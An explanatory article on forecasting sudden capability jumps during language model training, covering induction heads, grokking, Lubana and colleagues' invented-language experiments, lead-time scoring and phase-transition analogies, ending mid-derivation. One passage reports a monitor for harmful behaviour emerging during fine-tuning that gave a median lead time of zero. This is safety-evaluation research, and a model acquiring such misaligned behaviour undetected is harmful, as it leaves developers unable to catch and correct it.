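# Evaluations that anticipate sudden capability gains during model training

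## Sudden gains during training and what it means to predict them

Evaluations that anticipate sudden capability gains test a language model during training to find out whether it is about to acquire an ability it still lacks. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its average error usually falls smoothly as training goes on. But a model can go from almost no ability at some tasks to competence within a short stretch of training, and its average error gives little warning. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proposes finding what a group of suddenly learned tasks has in common, building a test for that common structure, and using the test to infer when a separate training run will show the same gains. Most of the evidence on this proposal and its alternatives comes from small models and a few abilities that researchers already understand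 well.

### Training runs, loss and accuracy

A training run turns a network of random numbers, called parameters, into a working model. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's prediction for every next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens slightly more probable. In Pythia, a public family of models for studying training, each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2 million tokens, and a run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025, *PolyPythias*). A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, saved at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step.

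The training configuration is the set of choices developers make before the run starts, such as batch size, context length (how much preceding text the model can use), model size and data. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, which in PolyPythias are the initial parameters and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in seed are independent repeats, but they are expensive, so most large models are trained only once. To see how much the seed matters, van der Wal's team added nine runs with new seeds to the existing run at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The fifty runs mostly developed alike, but two of the ten at the largest size ended with accuracy far from that of the other eight.

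Loss measures the error on a single prediction. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, expressed in units called nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 2.3 nats if it was one tenth. Average loss is the mean over all tokens. Accuracy on a task is the share of its questions that the model answers correctly.

A simple formula in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how the average can fall smoothly while accuracy on a task leaps. Suppose that a model learns separate skills, and that a fraction *p*ᵢ of all predictions depends on skill *i*. Then, at scale *s*,

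loss(*s*) ≈ the sum of *p*ᵢ over all skills *i* not yet learned at *s*.

A skill that matters for one prediction in 10,000 lowers this sum by 0.0001 when the model acquires it. At the same moment, accuracy on a task that tests only that skill goes from zero to 100%. If a few skills are common and many are rare, and the model learns the common ones first, the many small drops add up to a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) had already explained smooth scaling curves this way, as averages over small jumps, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) applied similar reasoning to stretches of a single run in which the loss curve looks uneventful. The formula is an idealisation, since real skills overlap and may not be learned all at once, but it explains why a flat or steadily falling loss curve is poor evidence that nothing abrupt is happening.

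### Jumps between model sizes and jumps within a run

A capability jump is a rapid rise in a model's performance on a task, either over a short stretch of training or between one model size and the next. Writers often call both "emergence", although they require different measurements.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergence by model size, counting an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A much-cited case is three-digit addition, described in an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Models did poorly at it until they reached a certain scale, and then performance rose suddenly, though researchers dispute how much of that rise comes from the scoring method.

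Researchers can detect sudden gains within a training run by testing the model at many checkpoints. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which indicates how much it uses the earlier text. The difference was below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of the run.

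A jump between model sizes doesn't show when the ability appeared during the larger model's training. It may have appeared in the first hundredth of training or the last, and it may have grown slowly. Conversely, a jump during training can be almost impossible to see by comparing finished models. The 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues measured hardly varied with model size, except that single-layer models never reached it. A suite such as *Pythia* (2023) lets researchers compare models by both size and stage of training, because it provides many checkpoints for models of several sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order.

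Lubana and colleagues apply their definition of emergence, which adds a condition about learned structure, to growth in data, compute or parameters. Their experiments concern growth in data. When every training step uses new text, a model that has seen more data is also further along in its run, so these experiments belong with the work on jumps within a run.

### The induction head

The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed comes from a simple ability. If a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model predicts B. They traced this ability to a pair of attention heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and its attention weights set how much comes from each position. Heads are arranged in layers, and a head in a later layer can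 use the output of heads in earlier layers.

Take the sequence A B C A, and ask for the next token. A previous-token head in an early layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. After that layer the positions hold the following information:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Token just before | none | A | B | C |

An induction head in a later layer operates at position 4, where the current token is A. It attends to position 2, whose "token just before" is also A, and copies the token there, which raises the probability of B. If we append B as position 5, the head attends to position 3, whose "token just before" is B, and predicts C. The pair of heads can continue a whole passage this way. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they raise the probability of "sat on the mat".

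The procedure works whatever A and B stand for, so researchers test for it on random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) typically gave the model a random string of 50 tokens twice in a row. Their main measure, the prefix-matching score, is the average attention a head gives from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. They also measured accuracy, which is how often the model's top prediction was the right token. Accuracy always rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, partly because it doesn't change when the right token climbs from last place among 50,257 candidates to second.

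The previous-token head is a precursor, meaning a measurable part of the mechanism that forms before the capability that depends on it. Olsson and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the architecture so that each position's attention could draw directly on the token before it. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the jump earlier. The evidence is strongest for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

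In their example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model predicts the end of "Dursleys" much better once the heads have formed, because the name has occurred before. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" has always been followed by "Dursley" until then.

### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples that comes long after a model has fitted its training examples almost perfectly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96. The model's accuracy on the training half was close to perfect before step 1,000, but it took nearly a million steps to reach that level on the other half.

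The model in that experiment trains on the same equations repeatedly and can memorise them. Lubana and colleagues studied training in which examples rarely repeat. Training data and unseen data are then not really different, so the model never goes through a period of doing well on one and badly on the other. They argue that explanations of grokking that rely on a phase of complete memorisation are therefore unlikely to account for the jumps they observed. Language models also train mostly on data that rarely repeats. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, report that no study has shown the numerical results from grokking to carry over directly to large-scale language model training. Grokking is convenient for testing a warning signal, but the results are weak evidence of how much notice the signal would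 give in other settings.

### What a prediction has to do

After a training run ends, researchers can usually find some quantity that changed before the jump. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for early warning comes from this kind of retrospective work, in which researchers analyse a mechanism after it has formed, derive a signal from it, and apply that signal to earlier checkpoints. A real prediction is made before the outcome, about a run that was not used to build the test.

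Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set out scoring rules for such predictions. His language-model experiments cover only induction, mostly in two-layer transformers, but other capabilities could use the same rules. The emergence time is the moment at which the score first passes a fixed threshold. Howe had earlier used half of each run's own maximum, and dropped it after a late outlier in one model suite distorted the maximum. (A threshold of that sort also has no value until the run is over.) The forecaster sees only the measurements so far and may raise one alarm. Lead time is the amount of training between alarm and jump:

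lead time = emergence time − alarm time.

An alarm at step 5,500 for a jump at step 6,500 has a lead time of 1,000 steps. An alarm after the jump receives no credit, and a jump without any alarm counts as a miss.

An accurate monitor can still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports on a monitor for harmful behaviour that appears during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In 24 runs where both the harmful behaviour and the alarm crossed the threshold, the alarm came before the behaviour 4 times, at the same step 16 times and after it 4 times, so the median lead was zero.

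An evaluation can maximise lead time by giving a warning at step 1 of every run. The false-alarm rate guards against this by measuring the share of runs that produce a warning among those in which the capability never appears. Calculating it requires such runs, which Howe created deliberately, either by removing all repetition from the training data, so that training did not reward induction, or by giving the model only one layer. A run that stopped too soon is a poor substitute, since the capability might have appeared with more training, making the warning correct.

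The forecast also has to beat a simple baseline, and the obvious one is training loss. In thirty of Howe's runs, which jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400, an alarm set at the best possible loss threshold ranked the runs almost exactly in the order in which they jumped (a rank correlation of 0.977). But the alarm went off a median of only 50 steps before the jump, so it was detecting each jump as it began. The correlation alone would have made this look like prediction.

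Predictions can also address different questions: whether a capability will appear, in what order several will appear, or when. Aoyama and colleagues studied the first question by varying how often pairs of tokens recur in the data and checking which models formed induction heads. The order may be the same in every run even if the times vary widely, so it gives a warning only after someone has observed the earlier capability, and it doesn't show how long the next will take. Timing is the hardest to predict. Aoyama and colleagues predicted it with a formula that uses batch size and context length and needs no measurement from the run itself. Such a formula gives the same time for every seed, but emergence times in Howe's thirty runs spread over 1,750 steps even though the runs shared one configuration.

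### Gaps between checkpoints

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a jump can be dated. In the Pythia runs that Howe examined, the models gained only about 0.02 nats from repetition in random text after 1.07 billion training tokens. At the next checkpoint, near 2.1 billion, the gain was 9.7 nats. A fairly gradual rise between the two checkpoints would have produced the same readings as a sudden jump.

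Pythia's early checkpoints are unusually close together. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports intervals of roughly 4 billion tokens for OLMo-3-7B and 210 billion for Apertus-8B, two newer public models. If induction heads form in Apertus at about the point that Olsson and colleagues found, the jump ends long before the first checkpoint after the start. Aoyama and colleagues excluded an earlier OLMo model because its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came too late to capture the jump. Researchers also tend to test only some of the available checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, used about twenty per model from the first trillion tokens.

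Infrequent testing during training is a problem for safety as well as for measurement. When a developer tests for a hazardous ability and does not find it, the result is evidence only about the checkpoint tested. If the ability can emerge within a few billion training tokens, the model may have it well before the next test. Barez and colleagues conclude that testing intermediate checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the final model.

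## First view: test for the structure that the tasks share

A model that lacks an ability scores near zero on a test for it, whether the ability will appear in a thousand training steps or never. Lubana and colleagues argue that when several abilities appear together, the model has probably just learned a structure that the tasks share. A test for that structure, or structure test, could then warn of gains on every task that depends on it, including tasks that have no test yet. They think this could be useful in regulation, because risk-based rules for AI assume that people can anticipate a system's abilities.

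### Three conditions for emergence

In the 2024 version of their paper, Lubana and colleagues count a capability as emergent, as data, compute or parameters grow, if it meets three conditions:

- performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability;
- several tasks show such an improvement at the same time;
- the model acquires a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to learning the capability, and progress on the capability correlates directly with the learning of that structure.

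Most definitions of emergence require only a sudden improvement. This view also requires several tasks to improve together, which excludes an isolated jump that might come from some peculiarity of one task. It further requires that the tasks improve because the model has learned a structure they share, which gives evaluators something to measure. The main example is a language model learning that earlier text helps to predict the next token, after which its performance rises on many tasks at once. Syntax is a broader example, since it helps with any task that requires coherent sentences.

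Proponents of this view deliberately leave "structure" without a formal definition and say only that tasks should become easier once the model has learned it. This definition is easy to satisfy after the fact, because almost any group of tasks has something in common. A test for the structure makes the claim easier to disprove, because if performance on the tasks improves while the test score stays flat, the hypothesis about what they share is wrong.

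The idea has gone through several versions. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues presented an early one in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*. The latest, which Lubana and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025, replaces "nonlinear" with "discontinuous" and "structure" with "regularities". The second change affects what a test should look for. Their example of a fine-grained structure changed from the pair of attention heads behind induction, which is part of the model, to context-sensitivity, which is a property of the text. A regularity in the data is the same for every model trained on that data, and testers can look for signs of it in a model's output without examining the network. The 2025 definition also no longer requires the structure to be instrumental, only the correlation, although the appendix still uses "instrumental".

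### From one sentence to a procedure

The proposal about prediction takes up a single sentence of the paper. As a procedure, it has five steps:

1. Find tasks on which a model's performance rises at about the same point in training.
2. Form a hypothesis about what the tasks share.
3. Write a test that a model can pass only if it has learned the shared structure, and that doesn't require it to perform the tasks.
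4. Run the test on checkpoints from the original run, and check that the score rises with the tasks or before them.
5. Run the test during a separate training run, and infer from the score when the tasks will improve.

Suppose a model suddenly gets better at correcting essays, translating and summarising. One hypothesis is that it has learned grammar. To test this, the developer could use pairs of sentences that differ by one grammatical error and count how often the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. If that score had risen shortly before the three tasks improved, the developer would watch it in the next run. If it had risen at the same time, it would support the hypothesis but give no advance warning.

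The proposal is most plausible where the shared structure is hard to learn and the tasks are easy to learn once the model has learned that structure. Learning the structure is then the bottleneck, and the model learns the tasks soon after.

### An invented language

Lubana and colleagues tried the idea on an artificial language with a grammar and a set of type constraints. They knew what structures the language had, so they could check any sentence against them.

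The grammar is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols at random, with fixed probabilities, until only parts of speech remain. Every sentence starts as a subject phrase and a verb phrase. The verb phrase has a 40% chance of becoming a linking verb with a descriptor, as in "is tall", and a 40% chance of becoming a verb, a preposition and an object phrase, as in "walked to the building". Otherwise it becomes two verb phrases joined by a conjunction. This last rule can apply repeatedly, so the researchers capped sentences at 75 tokens.

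The type constraints limit which words can occur together, much as an English reader expects a man to walk but doesn't expect a telephone to. The language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. Each of its 10 classes has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. An entity can have only the properties of its own class, so each class has 162,000 valid pairs. Only a random 15% of those pairs can occur in the training data, so a typical entity appears with about 270 of its 1,800 valid properties. To handle the other pairs, the model has to learn which entities and properties belong to the same class.

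In the sample sentence "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496", subj5 is the entity, descriptor1496 is the property, and each has an adjective in front of it. Descriptive sentences like this one give an entity a property, while relative sentences connect a subject to an object through a verb.

The model was a transformer with two layers and two attention heads in each. It trained for up to 100,000 steps on batches of 128 new sentences, which came in the form of three tasks:

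| Task | Share of training data | Input | Required output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 80% | Nothing | Any valid sentence | Grammaticality and type checks |
| Unscrambling | 10% | A sentence with its words in random order | The original sentence | Share of sentences exactly right, and share of tokens in the right place |
| Conditional generation | 10% | A few words | A valid sentence that contains them | Share of those words that appear |

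The structure tests are the scores for free generation. For grammaticality, a parser checks whether the model's sentence follows the grammar. The relative type check tests whether the subject, verb and object can occur together, and the descriptive type check does the same for an entity and its descriptor. Because the free generation task supplies the structure tests, they might anticipate jumps only in the other two tasks, unscrambling and conditional generation. Wei and colleagues had already reported sudden gains in unscrambling in large language models.

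### Three phases of learning

Lubana and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds and found three phases. In the first, the model began to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 steps, and its attention patterns quickly came to reflect how the grammar groups words. Performance on unscrambling and conditional generation remained poor. The only sign of progress was in a finer score for unscrambling, the share of tokens in the right place, which began to rise at the same time as grammaticality.

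The second phase began at around 1,000 steps, when grammaticality first reached its maximum. The relative type check went from almost zero to perfect, and the loss on all three tasks dropped. Soon after, performance on unscrambling and conditional generation rose suddenly. The gain in unscrambling came from relative sentences, which a model can unscramble without knowing which descriptors suit which entities.

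The researchers classified sentences by length, counting those of up to six tokens as descriptive (correct for about 94% of them) and those of seven to nine tokens as relative (correct for about 85%). The model therefore learned to unscramble the longer sentences first. Based on length alone, one would expect the opposite order, so the result supports their explanation.

Another measurement in the 2024 version by Lubana and colleagues shows that the model learned the two structures separately. They tracked the probability the model gave to grammatical sentences with mismatched words, the equivalent of "the telephone walks." While the model was learning the grammar, both these sentences and valid ones became more probable. When it learned the type constraints, the probability of the mismatched sentences fell sharply.

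During the second phase, the descriptive type check stayed just above 10%, the score a model would get by choosing descriptors at random from ten classes. In the third phase, which began at around 10,000 steps, the score rose from about 15% to 30–35%. Performance on unscrambling and conditional generation improved after a slight delay.

This last rise was slow. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. The curve had been nearly flat before the rise, so its slope changed abruptly, but the score did not jump as the relative type check score had. The word "discontinuous" in the 2025 definition therefore fits the second phase much better than the third.

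The final score is still informative, because memorising pairs of words could not have produced it. Lubana and colleagues estimate the score that memorisation alone would give. By step 10,000 the model has seen 1.28 million sentences, about a quarter of which (320,000) are descriptive. If the model must see a pair four times to memorise it, it can have memorised about 80,000 pairs, or 5% of the 1.62 million valid pairs in the language. Adding the 10% expected from guessing gives 15%, which matches the model's score at that point. Memorisation could raise the score with further training, but by the same estimate even a model that had memorised every pair in the training data would score only about 25%. A score above 30% means that the model had begun to accept valid pairs it had never seen, which it could do only by inferring something about the classes.

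### Changing the number of properties

Two curves that rise together in one experiment may do so by coincidence. To test the connection, Lubana and colleagues repeated the training with different numbers of descriptive properties, from 14,800 to 38,800 in increments of 1,600. More properties should make only the descriptive constraints harder to learn, and that is what they found. With more properties, the model learned the grammar and the relative constraints as early as before, and it unscrambled relative sentences as early too. The rises in the descriptive type check and in unscrambling for descriptive sentences both came later. The pattern was the same with 1,800 entities, and weaker with two classes instead of ten.

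This is the best evidence in the experiment that the tasks depend on the structures, but the rarity of individual descriptors could also explain it. A model can restore the word order of the sample sentence about subj5 from the parts of speech alone (adjective, subject, linking verb, adjective, descriptor), without having learned whether descriptor1496 suits subj5. It must still have learned that descriptor1496 is a descriptor, and with some 18,000 descriptors in the language, each one appears rarely. Adding properties makes each descriptor rarer still, which could delay both the type check and the unscrambling of descriptive sentences even if neither depended on the other. A language with the same vocabulary and no type constraints would distinguish the two explanations, but none of the researchers' variations removes the constraints.

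The variations also reveal a problem for lead time, because the structure test and the task it should anticipate shift by different amounts as the number of properties grows. The descriptive type check began to rise at a step roughly proportional to the square root of the number of properties, as the researchers' percolation model (which treats learning as the formation of links in a network) had predicted. For unscrambling, the step was proportional to the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Increasing the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6, therefore moves the structure test about 1.6 times later and unscrambling about 4.2 times later. With 1,800 entities, the exponent for unscrambling was close to 2, which makes the task almost 7 times later.

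A forecaster who measured the gap between test and task in the smallest language would therefore expect the jump in the largest language far too soon. The structure test can still indicate that an improvement is coming, but predicting when requires knowing how the gap changes with the training configuration. In this experiment, the researchers learned how it changes only by completing all the runs.

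### Grammar in BERT

The example of syntax comes from a more realistic model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, as it trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object or between a noun and its adjective. To measure this structure, the researchers used the attention weights to infer which word each word depends on, and compared the result with expert annotations of 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable.

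With all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this drop and BLiMP accuracy rose abruptly later in it, so the structure came first, as the proposal requires.

Chen and colleagues then intervened in training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever attention connected grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, the attention structure did not form and grammatical ability did not jump. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation. Lubana and colleagues changed only the data and made no comparable intervention inside their model.

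Other results from the same experiments complicate the use of the attention score as a test. Rewarding grammatical attention throughout training improved the model early on but made it worse later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps, although the advantage faded with longer training. Among models that differed only in seed, the score did not correlate with grammatical ability. A sharp rise in the score during a run therefore seems to be informative about the timing of a gain, but the score is of little use for judging which of two finished models is better at grammar.

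In a live run, these onsets would also give less warning than their lead times suggest. Chen and colleagues define an onset as the point where a curve accelerates most, and they calculate it from measurements on both sides of that point. An observer would have to wait for the later measurement before dating the onset.

### From explanation to forecast

Lubana and colleagues describe their goal as mainly demonstrative, and their experiment covers only the middle of the procedure. They designed the structures themselves and knew which tasks might need them, so they did not have to find a group of tasks and guess what it shared. A natural language has far more candidate structures, and a wrong guess could yield a test whose score happens to rise at the right time in one run and at the wrong time in the next.

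Lubana and colleagues also did not score a forecast on a held-out run. In the 2024 version of their paper, they described grammaticality and the type constraints as "sufficient to approximately predict" when tasks would suddenly improve, but the 2025 version does not include this passage. In both versions, they located the transitions after training had ended, mainly by plotting the complete curves for different numbers of properties and rescaling the horizontal axis until the curves lined up. For unscrambling, they also fitted two straight lines to each curve and took their intersection as the transition, which gave an exponent of 1.4 instead of 1.5. Both methods require the part of the curve after the jump.

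Howe's scoring rules would require a threshold for raising an alarm, and choosing one is hard. An alarm on grammaticality would have gone off after about 100 steps, roughly 900 steps before performance on unscrambling jumped. An alarm on the relative type check would have gone off at about 1,000 steps, shortly before the jump. A forecaster could prefer the later alarm only by knowing, as the researchers did for their invented language, that grammar was not enough and that relative constraints were the last thing missing.

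The experiment cannot provide a false-alarm rate either, because every run included training on unscrambling and conditional generation, and both abilities appeared. A false alarm could occur if the training data contained only free generation. The model would presumably learn the grammar and the type constraints on much the same schedule and pass every structure test, but never learn to unscramble a sentence. Learning the shared structure may be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it.

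Averaging across runs is a smaller concern. If three runs jump at different times, their average rises more gradually than any of them, and it cannot show whether the structure test rose before the task in each run. For their main setting, Lubana and colleagues also plotted the runs individually and found only small differences in timing. This may not hold in other settings. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when a capability appears depends heavily on the model's random initial parameters. Where that is so, a test that did well on the average of three runs might still forecast poorly for the single run that a developer can afford.

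Lubana and colleagues left language models to future work. They suggested looking in public checkpoints, such as Pythia's, for the regularities behind sudden gains, and then checking whether those regularities predict when capabilities appear. They suggested starting with capabilities that resemble the one in their experiment, where a model must learn separate pieces of knowledge and then combine them in ways it has not seen. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* has since examined a related idea in language models by comparing the order in which tasks emerge.

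## Order parameters in physics and the percolation model

The idea of testing for a shared structure comes from physics, where an order parameter is a quantity that shows which phase a system is in. Lubana and colleagues treat grammaticality and the type checks in their invented language as order parameters. They also use percolation, the theory of how separate links join into one large network, to predict how the rise in scores on the descriptive type check should shift when the language has more words. The mathematics of percolation is exact, but applying it to a transformer is an analogy, as is much of the comparison with physics.

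### Freezing and magnetisation

A phase is a range of conditions within which a system's properties change fairly smoothly, and a phase transition is a change from one phase to another. The control parameter is the quantity, such as temperature, that causes the transition as it varies. The order parameter measures an arrangement that is present in one phase and absent in the other.

When a flat layer of particles freezes into a crystal, each particle typically has six neighbours at the corners of a hexagon. The bond-orientation order parameter measures how close the neighbours come to this pattern. For a particle with *N* neighbours at angles θ,

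Ψ₆ = (1/*N*) × the sum of exp(6*i*θ) over the neighbours.

Each term is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction 6θ. In a perfect hexagon the neighbours are 60° apart, so the arrows are 360° apart and all point the same way, and their average has length 1. Two neighbours 30° apart give arrows 180° apart, which cancel. In simulations of soft, cell-like particles, *Solid-Liquid Transition of Deformable and Overlapping Active Particles* (2019) reports an average close to 1 in the solid and close to 0 in the liquid.

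This quantity does not distinguish a liquid from a gas, since neither has a hexagonal pattern, but density does. Lubana and colleagues write a solid as (1, 1), a liquid as (1, 0) and a gas as (0, 0), where density comes first and both quantities are scaled from 0 to 1. They compare these states with a model that has learned both of two capabilities, only one, or neither.

Magnetisation is a simpler order parameter. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a small magnet, called a spin. In the Ising model, a standard simplification, every spin is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and the magnetisation is the average of all the spins. If 60% point up and 40% point down, the magnetisation is 0.2. Above a critical temperature, heat keeps the spins disordered and the average is zero. When the iron cools below that temperature, neighbouring spins align and the average moves away from zero in either direction.

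### First-order and second-order transitions

In a first-order transition, such as the freezing of water, the order parameter jumps from one value to another. In a second-order transition, such as the onset of magnetisation in cooling iron, it grows continuously from zero. Physicists explain the difference using free energy, which combines a system's energy with its disorder. At a fixed temperature, a system in equilibrium has the lowest possible free energy. The physicist Lev Landau proposed writing the free energy as a simple function of the order parameter *m*, so that the equilibrium state is the lowest point on a curve.

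For a second-order transition, the curve can be

*F*(*m*) = *rm*² + *m*⁴,

where *r* falls as the system cools and equals zero at the critical temperature. While *r* is positive, the only valley is at *m* = 0. When *r* becomes negative, that point turns into a hilltop with a valley on either side, at *m* = ±√(−*r*/2). The valleys are at ±0.1 when *r* is −0.02 and at ±0.2 when *r* is −0.08. The order parameter therefore grows without a leap, although it grows very steeply at first.

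For a first-order transition, the curve can be

*F*(*m*) = *rm*² − 2*m*⁴ + *m*⁶.

When *r* = 1, this equals *m*²(*m*² − 1)², which has three equally deep valleys, at −1, 0 and 1. The middle valley is the deepest when *r* is slightly above 1 and the outer two are when it is slightly below, so the equilibrium value jumps from 0 to about 1 in size as *r* falls past 1. But the middle valley survives until *r* reaches zero, so the system may stay there for some time after the outer valleys have become deeper. This is why water can remain liquid below its freezing point, and when it freezes depends partly on chance.

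The same material can undergo a first-order or a second-order transition, depending on which control parameter changes. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes a magnet below its critical temperature in a magnetic field. When the field reverses, the magnetisation flips in a first-order transition. Cooling the same magnet through its critical temperature with no field produces a second-order transition.

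### How a test score compares with an order parameter

An order parameter should be zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) relates this usage to symmetry. A liquid looks the same on average from every angle, so the average of exp(6*i*θ) over all directions θ has to be zero. A hexagonal crystal looks the same only after turns of 60°, so its average can differ from zero. Nothing comparable forces a test score to be zero before a model learns the structure. Before its main rise, the score on the descriptive type check was about 10% from guessing and about 15% with memorised pairs. Evaluators can subtract such a baseline only if they know it. The score on the relative type check went from almost zero to perfect, so it behaved much more like an order parameter.

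Physicists can often derive an order parameter from the symmetry that a transition breaks. Sethna (1992) describes this procedure in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, but adds that finding the right quantity is not always straightforward and took many years for superconductors. Physicists also use trial and error. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011), a study of simulated water, uses a measure of sixfold orientation because it proved particularly good at distinguishing liquid water from ice. Measures of molecular motion were less useful in the conditions of interest, since a very cold liquid hardly flows and defects in a crystal can move.

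Researchers who study language models usually have to guess the order parameter. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length of the words it produced and how many were correct, found an abrupt change that was not apparent in the loss, and proposed word coherence as the order parameter. Word coherence plausibly describes what changed, but no theory identified it in advance. Derivations exist for some simpler networks. Hong and Hong summarise one by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel for grokking in a two-layer network, in which one valley corresponds to memorising the examples and another to learning the rule, making grokking a first-order transition.

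Kadanoff explains that, strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. The free energy of a finite Ising model comes from a sum of finitely many smooth terms, and such a sum cannot have a sudden break. A small magnet responds gradually to a changing field, and the response becomes steeper as the number of spins grows. An ordinary piece of iron has so many atoms that its response looks like a true jump.

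For a training run, it is often unclear which number should grow to infinity, though some theories specify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a simplified attention model in which the dimension of the data grows to infinity, the length of the prompts and the number of training tasks grow in proportion to it, and the number of prompts grows in proportion to the square of the dimension. In that limit, a model trained on too few different tasks memorises them, while one trained on enough can handle new tasks. Without such a limit, a steep curve by itself is weak evidence of a phase transition. The evidence would be stronger if the curve became steeper as the system grew.

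Physical order parameters also usually describe equilibrium. An experimenter can hold a magnet at a constant temperature until it settles, or raise the temperature again and watch the magnetisation disappear. A training run passes through each step once, and the model at step 5,000 has not reached equilibrium. Hong and Hong cite a review by Bahri and colleagues, who caution that deep learning takes place far from equilibrium and that "phase transition" is therefore a metaphor. Percolation largely avoids this problem because the size of a network's largest cluster depends only on which links are present, not on how quickly or in what order they appeared.

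The analogy alone gives no reason to expect advance warning. An order parameter is zero until the transition, so it can show that a phase has changed but not that it is about to. Near a second-order transition, physicists can look for growing fluctuations instead. The lead time evaluators hope to get from a structure test comes from the delay between when a model learns a structure and when it can perform the tasks that depend on it.

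### Words as a network

The percolation model concerns the descriptive constraints, where the transformer has to accept valid pairs of entities and properties that it has never seen together. Lubana and colleagues represent each entity and each property as a node. The network starts with no links, and each training sentence that combines an entity with a property links their two nodes. Every link runs between an entity and a property, so the network is a bipartite graph.

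Their smallest example has three entities and three properties. A 1 in the matrix *D* means that the pair has occurred in training:

| *D* | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The training data never describes a lawyer as stoic, but it gives indirect evidence. Lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic. This chain has three links: lawyer–walk, walk–man and man–stoic. Multiplying matrices finds all such chains at once. The product *DD*ᵀ, where *D*ᵀ is *D* with its rows and columns exchanged, counts the properties that each pair of entities shares:

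| *DD*ᵀ | man | lawyer | telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this by *D* counts the routes of three links from each entity to each property:

| *DD*ᵀ*D* | walk | stoic | ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for lawyer and stoic has changed from 0 to 1. The entry for lawyer and ring stays at 0 however many times we multiply by *DD*ᵀ, because no chain connects the two. The network has two clusters, one with man, lawyer, walk and stoic, and the other with telephone and ring. The order parameter is the share of nodes in the largest cluster, here four out of six.

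A single sentence about a man ringing would join the two clusters and make every combination appear valid, including a walking telephone. The invented language has no such sentences because its classes do not overlap, but ordinary English has many, so a realistic version would have to weigh frequent links against rare ones. Lubana and colleagues point to the related statistical problem of recovering hidden groups from a network that also has links between groups. The number of links needed to distinguish the groups grows with network size in the same way as the percolation threshold.

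### Where the threshold lies

Let |*E*| be the number of entities, |*K*| the number of properties, and *p* the probability that any given pair has a link. If we start at one entity, it has links to about *p*|*K*| properties. Each of these has links to about *p*|*E*| other entities. Going from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities by

*R* = *p*|*K*| × *p*|*E*| = *p*²|*E*||*K*|.

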